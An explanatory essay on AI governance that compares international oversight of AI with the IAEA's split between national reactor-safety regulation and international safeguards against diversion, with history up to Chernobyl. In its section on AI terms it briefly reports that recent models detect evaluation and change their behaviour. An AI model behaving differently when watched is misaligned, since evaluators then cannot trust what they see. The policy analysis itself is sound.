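# Should AI safety stay national if an AI accident could be global?

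## How nuclear rules treat accidents and diversion

Each country's own nuclear regulator is responsible for preventing accidents at the country's reactors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn the material in those reactors into bombs. People who want an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) often take the IAEA as their model. That model can bring the same division to AI, with states responsible for the safety of AI systems at home and international inspectors looking for forbidden uses. But an accident with an AI system that nobody can control might harm every country, wherever it began, and might be impossible to undo.

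### One fuel, two dangers

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. This leaves behind intensely radioactive products, which can escape if the fuel overheats. It also turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a weapon. The same fuel rods therefore pose a risk of accident and a risk of bomb-making, and each risk has its own body of rules.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their harm. Nuclear security means protecting material and facilities from theft and sabotage by people other than the state. Safeguards are the international accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are meant to detect diversion, which is moving nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. Security and safeguards are easy to confuse because both concern missing material,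 but safeguards check on the government rather than on thieves and saboteurs. In the agency's *Nuclear Law* (2022), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi counts safety, security and safeguards among the four pillars of the field. The fourth is liability, the rules on who pays for damage.

The IAEA grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953, and it opened in Vienna in 1957. Most of its inspectors' work now comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let the IAEA check.

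### A reactor and its safety regulator

Before a utility can start a power reactor in a country that has joined the NPT and has no nuclear weapons, it must convince the country's own regulator that the proposed safety measures are adequate. The IAEA (2025) teaches this general rule in its training courses. The regulator sets conditions, sends its inspectors into the plant, orders repairs and can have the reactor shut down. Its powers come from national law and the details vary (in some countries a minister signs the licence and the regulator advises), but the utility does not need a licence from the IAEA in any country.

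The IAEA mostly gives advice on safety. Article III of its Statute, the treaty that founded it, lets the IAEA set safety standards but apply them only to its own operations, operations it assists, and others whose governments ask. For power reactors, the IAEA wrote codes of practice, which set out objectives and minimum requirements, and safety guides, which recommend ways to meet them. Its drafters began by collating existing national guides and practices, so the expertise came largely from national regulators. Many countries now write the standards into their own law, which binds utilities and which the national regulator enforces.

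A government can also invite a team to review its regulatory system. The team compares the system with the IAEA's standards and gives recommendations, suggestions and notes on good practice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). This is a form of peer review, in which outsiders examine a country's or an operator's safety and can criticise it but cannot require changes. The practice has a long history. Early IAEA missions helped national licensing authorities in more than 30 developing countries assess the safety of research reactors and power plants, before and after installation.

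### The same reactor under safeguards

The reactor comes under the second system through a safeguards agreement between its state and the IAEA. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities and sets up a national system to track it. The state declares its stock in an initial report and sends the IAEA design information on the reactor, including its location, how fuel will move through it and how the operator will keep records. States once had until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to supply the first of this design information. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a tighter rule, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1992 and states accepted by exchange of letters. This rule requires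 the information as soon as a government decides to build a reactor or authorise its construction.

Then the accounting starts. The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones for which the operator can determine everything that comes in, goes out and remains. For each area the arithmetic is that of a warehouse:

book inventory = last physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

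Inventory increases include fuel deliveries and the plutonium the reactor produces. Decreases include shipments out and the uranium the reactor uses up. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of each month and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. At a plant that handles uranium as powder, the recorded and measured inventories never match exactly, and the argument is over how much of the gap is measurement error. A reactor is easier to check because the fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies that an inspector can count.

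Counting fuel assemblies helps only if nobody swaps or removes them between counts. So the IAEA puts tamper-indicating seals on containers and installs its own surveillance equipment, typically cameras, where the state has agreed to the details. Under INFCIRC/153, accounting is the fundamental measure, and seals and cameras complement it.

Inspectors then compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the fuel. The IAEA's template allows one sixth of a man-year for routine inspection of a power reactor. A man-year here means 300 days of one inspector's time, at no more than eight hours a day, so the allowance is 50 days a year. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice, though it may make some visits unannounced. On routine visits, inspectors may see only agreed "strategic points" and the relevant records. If that leaves questions open, the IAEA can seek a special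 inspection with wider access, which it has to negotiate with the state. If the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, finds the matter essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay.

If a state's nuclear material accounts still do not add up, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute. The director general passes the report to the Board, which calls on the state to put things right and reports the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and call for the return of supplied materials, and the IAEA can suspend the state's privileges as a member. The Security Council decides on sanctions. In *Case Study*, which examines safeguards with AI in mind, Von Knebel rates the IAEA's own powers at this stage as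 only symbolic and the process as prone to politicisation. That seems fair as far as punishment goes, but the Board has an advantage at the earlier reporting step because it need not prove that a diversion took place. Under INFCIRC/153, it can send its report once it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state that blocks the cameras and loses the records can still be reported.

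For its first two decades, this inspection system concentrated on material that states had declared. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 showed that inspectors could miss undeclared activities. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. In states that accept it, the IAEA is better able to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

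Safeguards inspectors are not safety inspectors. Under the IAEA's template, they may not operate the plant or direct its staff, and they must work without affecting its safety. They follow the site's health and safety rules but do not judge them. An accident can appear in the safeguards accounts, but only as a bookkeeping entry. The list of permitted inventory decreases includes "other loss", such as theft or irretrievable loss in an operational accident.

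### What counts as diversion, and how much

The nineteen paragraphs of definitions at the end of INFCIRC/153 do not include diversion. Its meaning has to be inferred from paragraph 28, where the IAEA says safeguards aim to detect in good time the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons, to other nuclear explosives, or "for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Drawing on this paragraph, the IAEA's *Glossary* formally defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for any of those ends. VCDNP (2022), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that "diversion" is not a term of art and should keep its ordinary English sense. For safeguards, that would mean using material under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose that the agreement prohibits.

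The two readings mostly agree, but the words "purposes unknown" matter in practice because an inspector who finds fuel missing does not also have to show that it went into a bomb. Both readings apply only to material that a state has promised to keep peaceful, so no use of other plutonium counts as diversion.

Inspectors must be able to notice when a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing. This is the approximate amount from which the IAEA judges that it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium figure counts only that isotope, so it corresponds to 125 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment but only about 28 kg at 90 per cent. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor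 fuel, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against reading them as critical masses.

The IAEA also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components, and it has used these times to set how soon it must detect a loss. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Spent fuel is the main worry for the reactor in the example. A large reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of it a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium, or about 25 significant quantities.

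| | Nuclear safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who is under examination | The operator of the reactor | The state |
| Who examines | The national regulator; IAEA teams by invitation | IAEA inspectors |
| What they measure | Design, equipment, procedures, staff, radiation doses | Quantities of nuclear material; the state of records and seals |
| What is binding | National law and the licence; IAEA standards where the IAEA assists or the state has agreed | The safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA |
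| What follows a failure | Orders to repair, penalties, shutdown, all under national law | A report to the IAEA Board, then to the Security Council |

After the Chernobyl accident, states took on new safety duties by treaty in 1986 and 1994, but they did not give the IAEA the power to license or close a reactor.

### Exceptions on both sides

International inspection does not reach every state equally. The NPT does not oblige its five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards. Each has instead voluntarily offered a list of some or all of its civilian facilities, from which the IAEA chooses. According to the IAEA, they did this partly to calm fears that inspection would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA's conclusions about these five states are therefore limited. Nuclear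 Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA found that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items. Even a state under full safeguards may withdraw material for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, are both among the five states whose safeguards are voluntary.

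The exception on the safety side is more surprising, because the IAEA had real power from the start over safety in any project it assisted. Under Article XII of the Statute, the IAEA may examine the design of a reactor in such a project and withhold approval if the design fails to meet health and safety standards. It may also prescribe safety measures and send inspectors to check that the state observes them, with access "at all times to all places and data" they need. If the state does not correct a breach, the IAEA may take back the materials and equipment.

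The Board turned these powers into working rules in *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (IAEA, 1960). A state could propose its own safety standards, but the IAEA decided whether they were good enough and could demand further measures. Each year the state had to report excessive radiation exposures and releases of radioactive waste. It had 48 hours to report a major incident, meaning one that exposed somebody to more than 12 rem (120 millisieverts) or revealed a defect that might do so. The IAEA could inspect the more hazardous operations up to twice a year, and any covered operation after a major incident or on the Board's instruction. The state remained responsible, and the IAEA accepted no liability.

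International safety inspection was already lawful before 1986, with binding standards and a reporting deadline. It applied only to countries that took the IAEA's help or asked for its supervision. A country that built a reactor without either could decline inspection, and the IAEA's inspectors lacked the consent of the states with reactors of their own. The drafters also knew that neighbouring countries had a stake, because the IAEA's 1960 rules list other states "that might be adversely affected" among those with a primary interest in safe operation.

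### The same words for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but often does not, since developers who notice the problem in time can retrain the system or switch it off.

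An AI accident, then, is a failure that nobody intended, such as a misaligned system doing damage or operators losing control of it. It is global if it seriously harms most countries, wherever it starts. Misuse, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power grid, is not an accident, and neither is a security breach, such as a spy copying the weights. The safety regulator would have to judge how the system behaves, and here the nuclear comparison is already weaker, because a reactor's cooling pumps do not run better when an inspector is present. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

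Diversion, for AI, would mean moving models or chips to a forbidden or hidden use. For example, a government might declare a data centre for civilian research and secretly train a model there beyond an agreed limit. As with plutonium, this counts as diversion only if the state has promised not to do it, and states have made no general treaty promise of this kind about weights or chips. Inspectors could at least count chips, much as they count fuel assemblies. Weights are harder to track because a government that copies a file to a secret site still has the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

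## Why accidents were left to national regulators

The IAEA's founders expected it to inspect reactors for safety as well as for diversion of nuclear material to military use. In 1957 the Preparatory Commission, the group of governments that planned the IAEA's first work, wanted it to hire safety inspectors and suggested combining their visits with safeguards inspections. By 1976 the IAEA had given up routine safety inspection. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, describes this change in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

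### How two kinds of inspection came apart

The first plans for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, were meant to prevent countries from making bombs. A US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal argued that inspectors could not do this while national governments ran their own atomic industries. It proposed an international authority that would own or control every activity leading to bomb material, including all reactors except "non-dangerous" ones. The committee used "dangerous" to mean useful for weapons, but an authority that ran the reactors would have had to run them safely too. Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and in 1947 proposed that governments keep their nuclear programmes, report on them and accept inspections. The United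 States and its allies found this too weak, and the talks ended in 1949 without agreement.

The negotiators who drafted the IAEA's Statute between 1954 and 1956 dropped international ownership. They gave the IAEA very similar powers over safety and over diversion in the projects it assisted. They expected many such projects, because uranium was scarce and countries would presumably come to the IAEA for it. Fischer writes that if countries had come, the IAEA's safety standards would have become legally binding in much of the industrial and developing world. But Bechhoefer and Stein, two US participants in the talks, predicted in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Canada would probably not ask for the IAEA's help in the foreseeable future. In that case, its safety powers would not reach the countries that knew most about reactors.

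Most other countries found suppliers elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to provide research reactors, and by the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Most of these agreements provided for the IAEA to take over the American safeguards eventually. Safeguards inspectors could therefore expect work even though the IAEA itself supplied little, while safety inspectors had no similar source of work.

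The Board also separated the two tasks in its written rules. In April 1959, the IAEA's *The Relevance and Method of Application of Agency Safeguards* (1959), a paper for the Board, still presented the duty to prevent military use alongside the duty to establish health and safety standards. In January 1960 the Board asked experts from seven countries, including both superpowers, to write procedures that dealt only with diversion. They delivered the IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960) in time for the March meetings, where the Board approved separate safety rules. By 1961 it had decided to keep the two kinds of inspection entirely separate. The IAEA never formally appointed a safety inspector, though staff from its health and safety division apparently made a few inspections in the early 1960s. In 1976 the Board replaced routine safety inspections with advisory missions, which needed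 the state's agreement.

Accidents were left to national regulators partly because safety was nobody's priority. An IAEA retrospective describes the laboratories, technical assistance and safety codes of the early years, then remarks that this was "hardly the reason" why nations had set up the IAEA. But low priority does not explain why governments kept refusing a treaty on reactor safety when they did consider one. The IAEA's staff had argued for such a treaty since the 1960s. Five arguments might justify the refusal. Governments made some of them at the time, and others look more like later explanations.

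### Most of the harm falls at home

The fallout from a reactor accident is usually heaviest near the reactor. The country where it happens also loses the plant and its electricity, and has to move its own people. When most of the harm falls at home, a government that cares about its people has a motive to prevent accidents even without outside pressure. By contrast, a government has a motive to divert nuclear material to a secret bomb, because it gains a weapon while its neighbours bear the threat.

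The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 gives this argument some support. The reactor's core partly melted, but no significant radiation escaped the containment building and nobody was physically injured. The plant was still a heavy loss, and the US nuclear industry set up its own institute to collect and share incident reports. According to Fischer, nuclear establishments in Western Europe, Japan and elsewhere also took the lessons seriously, because they knew that a similar accident at home might end their own nuclear industries. Yet the accident also harmed foreigners, even though no fallout reached them. In 1979 customers worldwide ordered eight nuclear plants and cancelled fourteen earlier orders.

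Governments had long known that radiation could cross borders as well. In 1960 Western European countries agreed on common rules for compensating the victims of nuclear accidents. The rules, with later amendments, are in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989). The official commentary, in the version governments approved in 1982, warns that the effects of an accident "will not stop at political or geographical frontiers" and says that people on one side of a border should be no less well protected than people on the other. The convention makes the reactor's operator liable even if it was not at fault and requires it to carry insurance, but limits the amount of the liability and the time for claims. The Vienna Convention of 1963 offered a similar scheme to countries worldwide.

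Also in 1963, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA signed the first international agreement on helping one another after a nuclear accident. The Nordic countries had good reason to worry about each other's reactors. Sweden later ran one at Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, whose residents had rejected nuclear power for themselves and repeatedly complained about the plant.

All these agreements deal with what happens after an accident. The Paris commentary describes the liability rules as a supplement to measures for preventing accidents, which it leaves to others. Fischer calls it an anomaly that the IAEA had launched conventions on liability but none on reactor safety. So governments foresaw cross-border harm well before Chernobyl and arranged for compensation, but each kept control of prevention. This is consistent with a belief that most harm would occur at home, but it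 does not show that anyone relied on that belief. When governments defended national control in these years, they spoke of national responsibility, and the argument that most harm would occur at home was probably constructed later.

### A state cannot be its own inspector

Diversion is normally something a government does, and a national inspector works for that government, so other countries have no reason to trust the inspector's assurances and need an outside inspector. But a government wants to avoid accidents, so its safety inspectors have the same goal as its neighbours.

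Negotiators gave this reason from the beginning. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee distrusted national governments so much that it considered even international inspection inadequate. The Statute reflected more trust, but its safeguards were still written as a check on what governments did with the help they received.

The argument is strong on diversion but proves less about safety than it seems to. A good reason for sending international inspectors to count plutonium is not a reason for keeping them away from the cooling pumps. Leaving safety to national inspectors is justified only if they are independent of the people they inspect, and between 1946 and 1986 they often were not. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, Congress in 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress separated the two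 jobs only in 1974. In some other countries, the national nuclear energy agency kept both until after Three Mile Island. An undated IAEA text on the lessons of that accident and Chernobyl says that many countries still fell short of some of its criteria for a strong, independent regulator.

A government that has promised cheap nuclear electricity, or that owns the reactors, has a reason to hide that a reactor is unsafe. It warrants less suspicion than a government with a secret bomb programme, because it does not want an accident. But it may well want to avoid the expense and embarrassment of admitting that one is likely.

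### Plutonium can be weighed

International inspectors from rival countries need a test that gives the same result whoever applies it. Accounting for plutonium and uranium is such a test. Reactor safety depends on design, maintenance and the habits of managers, and competent engineers can disagree about all of these. States could therefore let international inspectors account for nuclear material, but had to leave judgements about safety to national regulators.

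Governments made the inspection of nuclear material international before they knew that it would work. In 1956, as the United States prepared for the conference on the IAEA's Statute, its scientists seriously doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. According to Fischer, they discussed marking nuclear material with substances that emit gamma rays, to make it easier to track, and produced "astronomically high" estimates of the number of inspectors that a single plant would need. The United States went ahead because it judged that withdrawing would embarrass President Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who worried less about bombs.

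The argument helps explain why safeguards later succeeded. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in the magazine Asterisk that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for weapons, and that the plants that make them are the places to watch. But he also thinks there is a clear understanding of what safe operation of a civilian reactor looks like, which weakens the contrast between safeguards and safety. Safeguards also require judgement as well as counting. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where peaceful use ends.

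In the 1970s, utilities were ordering 25 to 35 nuclear plants a year, often the first in their country, and governments were asking the IAEA to assess them. The IAEA chose to write common safety criteria rather than form a standing team to examine each project. In 1974 it began a programme of five codes and 47 guides on the siting, design and operation of power reactors. Experts from many countries managed to agree on the texts. The Board discussed whether to make them binding and decided to issue them as recommendations.

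Some of what matters for safety remained hard to put into a code. In 1980, about 700 specialists met in Stockholm to review reactor safety after Three Mile Island and found a weak point in how operators interacted with their controls, which an inspector cannot measure. This difficulty would justify leaving some discretion to inspectors, whether national or international, but it does not explain why states refused to be bound even by the requirements their experts agreed on.

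### Energy policy, secrets and legal responsibility

A body that can close a reactor has power over a country's electricity. To use that power well, it must see designs and operating records that companies consider secret. If it approves a reactor that later fails, people will ask whether it shares the blame. States that want to control their energy supply, protect their manufacturers and keep responsibility clear will therefore leave safety decisions to their own regulators.

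Governments used this argument more openly than the other four to oppose international safety rules. When the IAEA proposed its codes in 1974, some Western European experts resisted, and a few suspected a scheme to hold back the French and German nuclear industries by imposing American standards. Fischer considers the suspicion unfounded. After Three Mile Island, every member of the Board welcomed a larger safety programme, provided that voluntary contributions paid for the 1979 expansion. But France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom stressed, as they often had before, that national authorities bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, recommended two treaties, one on giving prompt notice of an accident and one on helping the country affected. The Board turned both down and said guidelines would be enough.

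Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle. The IAEA had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting accidents and smaller incidents at power plants, but it met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential and a record of faults could reflect badly on a manufacturer or operator. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, a smaller group of industrial countries, began a trial system in January 1980, and the IAEA extended it to its own interested members in 1983.

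The liability conventions made the operator alone liable for an accident and exempted builders and suppliers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), a later official commentary, justifies this on the ground that operators are in the best position to ensure the safety of their installations. A foreign licensing body would have complicated this arrangement, although the IAEA had shown in 1960 that it could set safety conditions and still disclaim liability.

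Sovereignty alone does not seem to explain why accidents were left to national regulators. Safeguards also intrude on energy policy and company secrets, and India fought to weaken them during the Statute talks for reasons of this kind, yet most states eventually let the inspectors in. The difference seems to have been that powerful states wanted safeguards and had something to offer in return. A country that wanted American reactors or fuel had to accept safeguards with them, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the two superpowers began to look for common ground in nuclear arms control. No comparable coalition pressed for international safety inspection. This fits Röhrlich's general observation that the rules that survived were the ones states would agree to, which were not always the most foolproof.

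### Accidents teach lessons

A reactor accident may do terrible damage, but it ends, and the country and its nuclear industry can recover. Engineers find the cause, and operators elsewhere correct the same fault. If both are true, the world can tolerate some mistakes by separate national regulators, because each mistake makes the next one less likely. Failing to stop a government from secretly building a bomb is harder to correct afterward.

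The record before 1986 partly supports this. The IAEA analysed a fatal 1958 accident at a research reactor in Vinča, Yugoslavia, and later published studies of all unclassified reactor accidents. After Three Mile Island, operators improved their training and control rooms. Eighteen years later, Fischer reported that there had been no further serious accidents at nuclear power plants in the OECD countries or the developing world.

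The Soviet Union learned poorly from nuclear accidents. Accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at Chernobyl's Unit 1 in 1982 exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK, the Soviet design that both plants used. In 1983 engineers at Ignalina in Lithuania found a design fault in the RBMK's control rods. Fischer writes that the Soviet authorities knew about the defects and did little or nothing to correct them. The accident at Three Mile Island had no visible effect on the authorities either.

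An accident is a useful lesson only to people who hear about it and have the power and the will to act. The secrecy that governments defended on commercial or military grounds made people less likely to hear about accidents, and no international body could insist that those who did hear take action.

This argument also depends heavily on hindsight. The negotiators of 1956 had almost no experience of civilian power reactors and could not have known whether accidents would be survivable or instructive. Rafael Grossi makes a related point in the IAEA's *Nuclear Law*, describing the legal framework as largely the product of reactions to major events. The nearest thing to a contemporary statement of the argument came in 1979, when the Board agreed that countries should share the lessons of Three Mile Island but refused to make accident notification compulsory.

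### The home-share model

Of the five, only the argument that most harm is domestic predicts how much safety a government will choose. Simple arithmetic makes this argument more precise and shows when it fails.

Call the total harm from an accident *H*, and let the home share, *s*, be the fraction of that harm that falls on the country where the accident starts. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of the accident by Δp. On average it saves the world Δp × H, of which the home country receives the fraction *s*. A government that pays the whole cost and counts only harm at home will adopt the precaution if

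c < s × Δp × H

but the world as a whole gains whenever

c < Δp × H

If all the harm from an accident would fall at home, any precaution that is worth its cost to the world is also worth its cost to the home government. If some of the harm would fall abroad, the home government will decline some precautions that are worth their cost to the world.

Suppose a reactor upgrade costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a severe accident over the reactor's life from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The accident would do $400 billion of harm, so the upgrade saves the world an average of 0.005 × $400 billion, or $2 billion, which is twice what it costs. If the home share, the fraction of the harm that falls on the home country, is 0.8, that country saves $1.6 billion and its government pays for the upgrade. If the reactor is near a border and the home share is only 0.25, the country saves $0.5 billion and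 its government does not pay. The decision changes at a home share of 0.5, where the country's saving equals the cost of the upgrade.

A government with a low home share may still take precautions if the accident is large enough, because it weighs the absolute loss at home, *s* × *H*. With the same upgrade and a home share of 0.25, it would pay if the total harm exceeded $800 billion, since the loss at home would then exceed $200 billion, enough to justify the cost. The world might want further, more expensive precautions that this government would refuse.

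Compensation can also close the gap. If the home country had to pay foreigners for a fraction *f* of their losses, its effective share would rise from *s* to *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*). In the border case this passes 0.5 once *f* is more than one third, so a firm obligation to pay just over $100 billion of the $300 billion of foreign harm would be enough to get the upgrade built. The Paris and Vienna conventions applied this approach only weakly, because they placed the liability on the operator and allowed it to be limited. The Paris convention also excluded damage in countries that had not joined, unless the law of the operator's country covered it.

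The model generously assumes that a government knows the odds. Suppose the home share is 0.8 but officials believe the upgrade lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. They expect it to save the country $320 million and turn it down, although it would really save $1.6 billion. They would turn it down even if the home share were 1. The neglect of the RBMK's defects looks more like misjudged risk than indifference to foreigners, since the Soviet Union's own people lived closest to the reactors.

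It also leaves out captured regulators, who have come to serve the industry they oversee. A regulator learns most of what it knows about a plant from the operator, and operators have sometimes withheld information. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Nuclear Safety and International Governance* describes an industry that responded to growing public unease by resisting scrutiny and suppressing information that critics could use. In such a case, a government may have strong reasons to prevent an accident but never learn of the danger.

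Finally, the model treats the country as one decision-maker, but the operator has interests of its own. It loses money whenever the reactor is shut for repairs, so an upgrade may cost it much more than the price of the equipment. Its losses from an accident may also be limited. If they could not exceed $10 billion, including the wrecked plant, the $1 billion upgrade would save the operator only $50 million on average. Whatever the home share, the operator would install the upgrade only if the regulator ordered it.

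These failures need different remedies. Where the home share is low, the government understands the danger but chooses not to pay to reduce it, so other countries have to bind it, compensate it or make it liable. Where officials misjudge the risk or the operator misleads them, the country is failing to protect even itself. Outside reviewers could help in those cases without the power to compel, if they see what the national regulator has missed and someone in the country is willing to listen.

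## How states handled Chernobyl's fallout across borders

The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine was the first at a power reactor to do serious damage in other countries. The Soviet Union had no clear treaty duty to tell its neighbours about it or to compensate them.

### Two days without a warning

Linda Malone's legal study, *The Chernobyl Accident*, puts the start of the accident at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Explosions tore open reactor 4, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days. Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* show that military and civilian services made a huge effort to contain the fire, evacuate people and decontaminate the area. Buses emptied Pripyat, a town 4 kilometres from the plant, on the afternoon of 27 April, but the Soviet government had still not told any other country about the accident.

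On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on Sweden's Baltic coast more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, detected abnormally high radiation. They first suspected a leak at their own plant. Once it was clear that the radioactive material came from the east, Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. According to a paper in the collection of Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, the Soviet Union first denied any accident, then six hours later admitted to one without saying how bad it was.

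Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. The Soviet Union gave a fuller account at a meeting with the IAEA on 25 August, four months after the explosion, according to the chronology on The Option Space, a blog on AI governance. That account mainly blamed the plant's operators, but in 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their first report to give more weight to the reactor's design.

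The two lost days mattered because much of the early danger came from iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it is most harmful to children. A government that hears of an accident in time can keep cows indoors and stop the sale of fresh milk, but Sweden had no warning before the fallout arrived.

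### How much of the harm fell abroad

Instruments detected radioactive material from Chernobyl in Canada, Japan and the United States, though at levels that hardly mattered for health. The heaviest fallout landed much closer to the plant. The lawyer Julia Schwartz reports in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that about five million people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine still lived on contaminated land twenty years after the accident.

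The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, mapped the fallout by its caesium-137. This isotope takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so it determines how long farmland stays affected. A common threshold for contaminated land is 37 kilobecquerels per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). According to UNSCEAR's figures from 2000, about 146,000 square kilometres of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine exceeded this threshold, as did about 45,000 elsewhere in Europe. Sweden and Finland had the largest areas outside the Soviet Union, with nearly 12,000 square kilometres each, and Austria had more than 8,000. All the land above five times the threshold was in the three Soviet republics.

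The damage abroad was mostly to farming. In May 1986 the European Community suspended imports of meat, milk, vegetables and some other foods from the Soviet Union and six East European countries. At the end of the month it replaced the ban with limits on radioactive caesium of 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food and 600 for other food. Norway's general limit was also 600, but in November 1986 it allowed 6,000 in reindeer meat because the stricter limit would have ruined the Sami herders who lived by selling it. Britain restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last of these controls in 2012.

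The Soviet Union's share of the harm depends heavily on how one measures it. The country had about 76 per cent of the land contaminated above the lower threshold and all of the land above the higher one. In 1988 UNSCEAR estimated the total radiation dose that people in the northern hemisphere would receive from the accident, and put only about two fifths of it inside the Soviet Union. That share is lower because hundreds of millions of people elsewhere in Europe each received a very small dose. It is uncertain whether such small doses cause any cancers, and UNSCEAR has since advised against multiplying them by large populations to predict illness.

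The home share of the financial cost, by contrast, looks high. Schwartz puts the total cost over two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Belarus alone has estimated its losses at $235 billion over thirty years. If the total was $300 billion, foreign losses would have had to reach $60 billion to bring the home share down to 0.8, and spoiled milk, unsold vegetables and restricted sheep probably cost far less than that. Foreign losses would be larger if they included nuclear plants that other countries closed or never built. Italy, for example, voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and shut down its reactors. But that was partly a political choice, as was the strictness of each country's food limits, and people disagree about how much of such costs to blame on the accident.

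A home share of 0.8 or more seems reasonable when asking what the Soviet government had at stake. The government had strong selfish reasons to fix the reactor, and the accident happened anyway. This fits the earlier suggestion that misjudged risk did more harm here than indifference to foreigners.

The share of fallout that stayed within the country also depends on where the borders were. Ukraine, which became independent in 1991, had only about 22 per cent of the land above the lower contamination threshold. If it had been a separate country in 1986, the same explosion would have sent most of its fallout abroad, much of it into Belarus. Because the share that stays at home depends on a country's size and the wind as well as the technology, nobody could safely assume that it would be high in the next accident.

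### Writing a duty to warn

Soviet silence angered governments more than almost anything else about the accident, but it was hard to show that the silence broke the law. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, argued that international law already required states to give prompt warning of cross-border pollution. Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, reviewed the possible legal grounds in his chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume and found them weak. Good neighbourliness is a principle of customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states, but it is vague. The Soviet Union had joined a 1979 convention on air pollution, but lawyers doubted that it covered radioactivity.

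On 5 May 1986, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, declared that each country with nuclear power is fully responsible for the safety of its own installations and must promptly give other countries detailed information about accidents. The negotiations that summer addressed the duty to share information but not the responsibility for safety.

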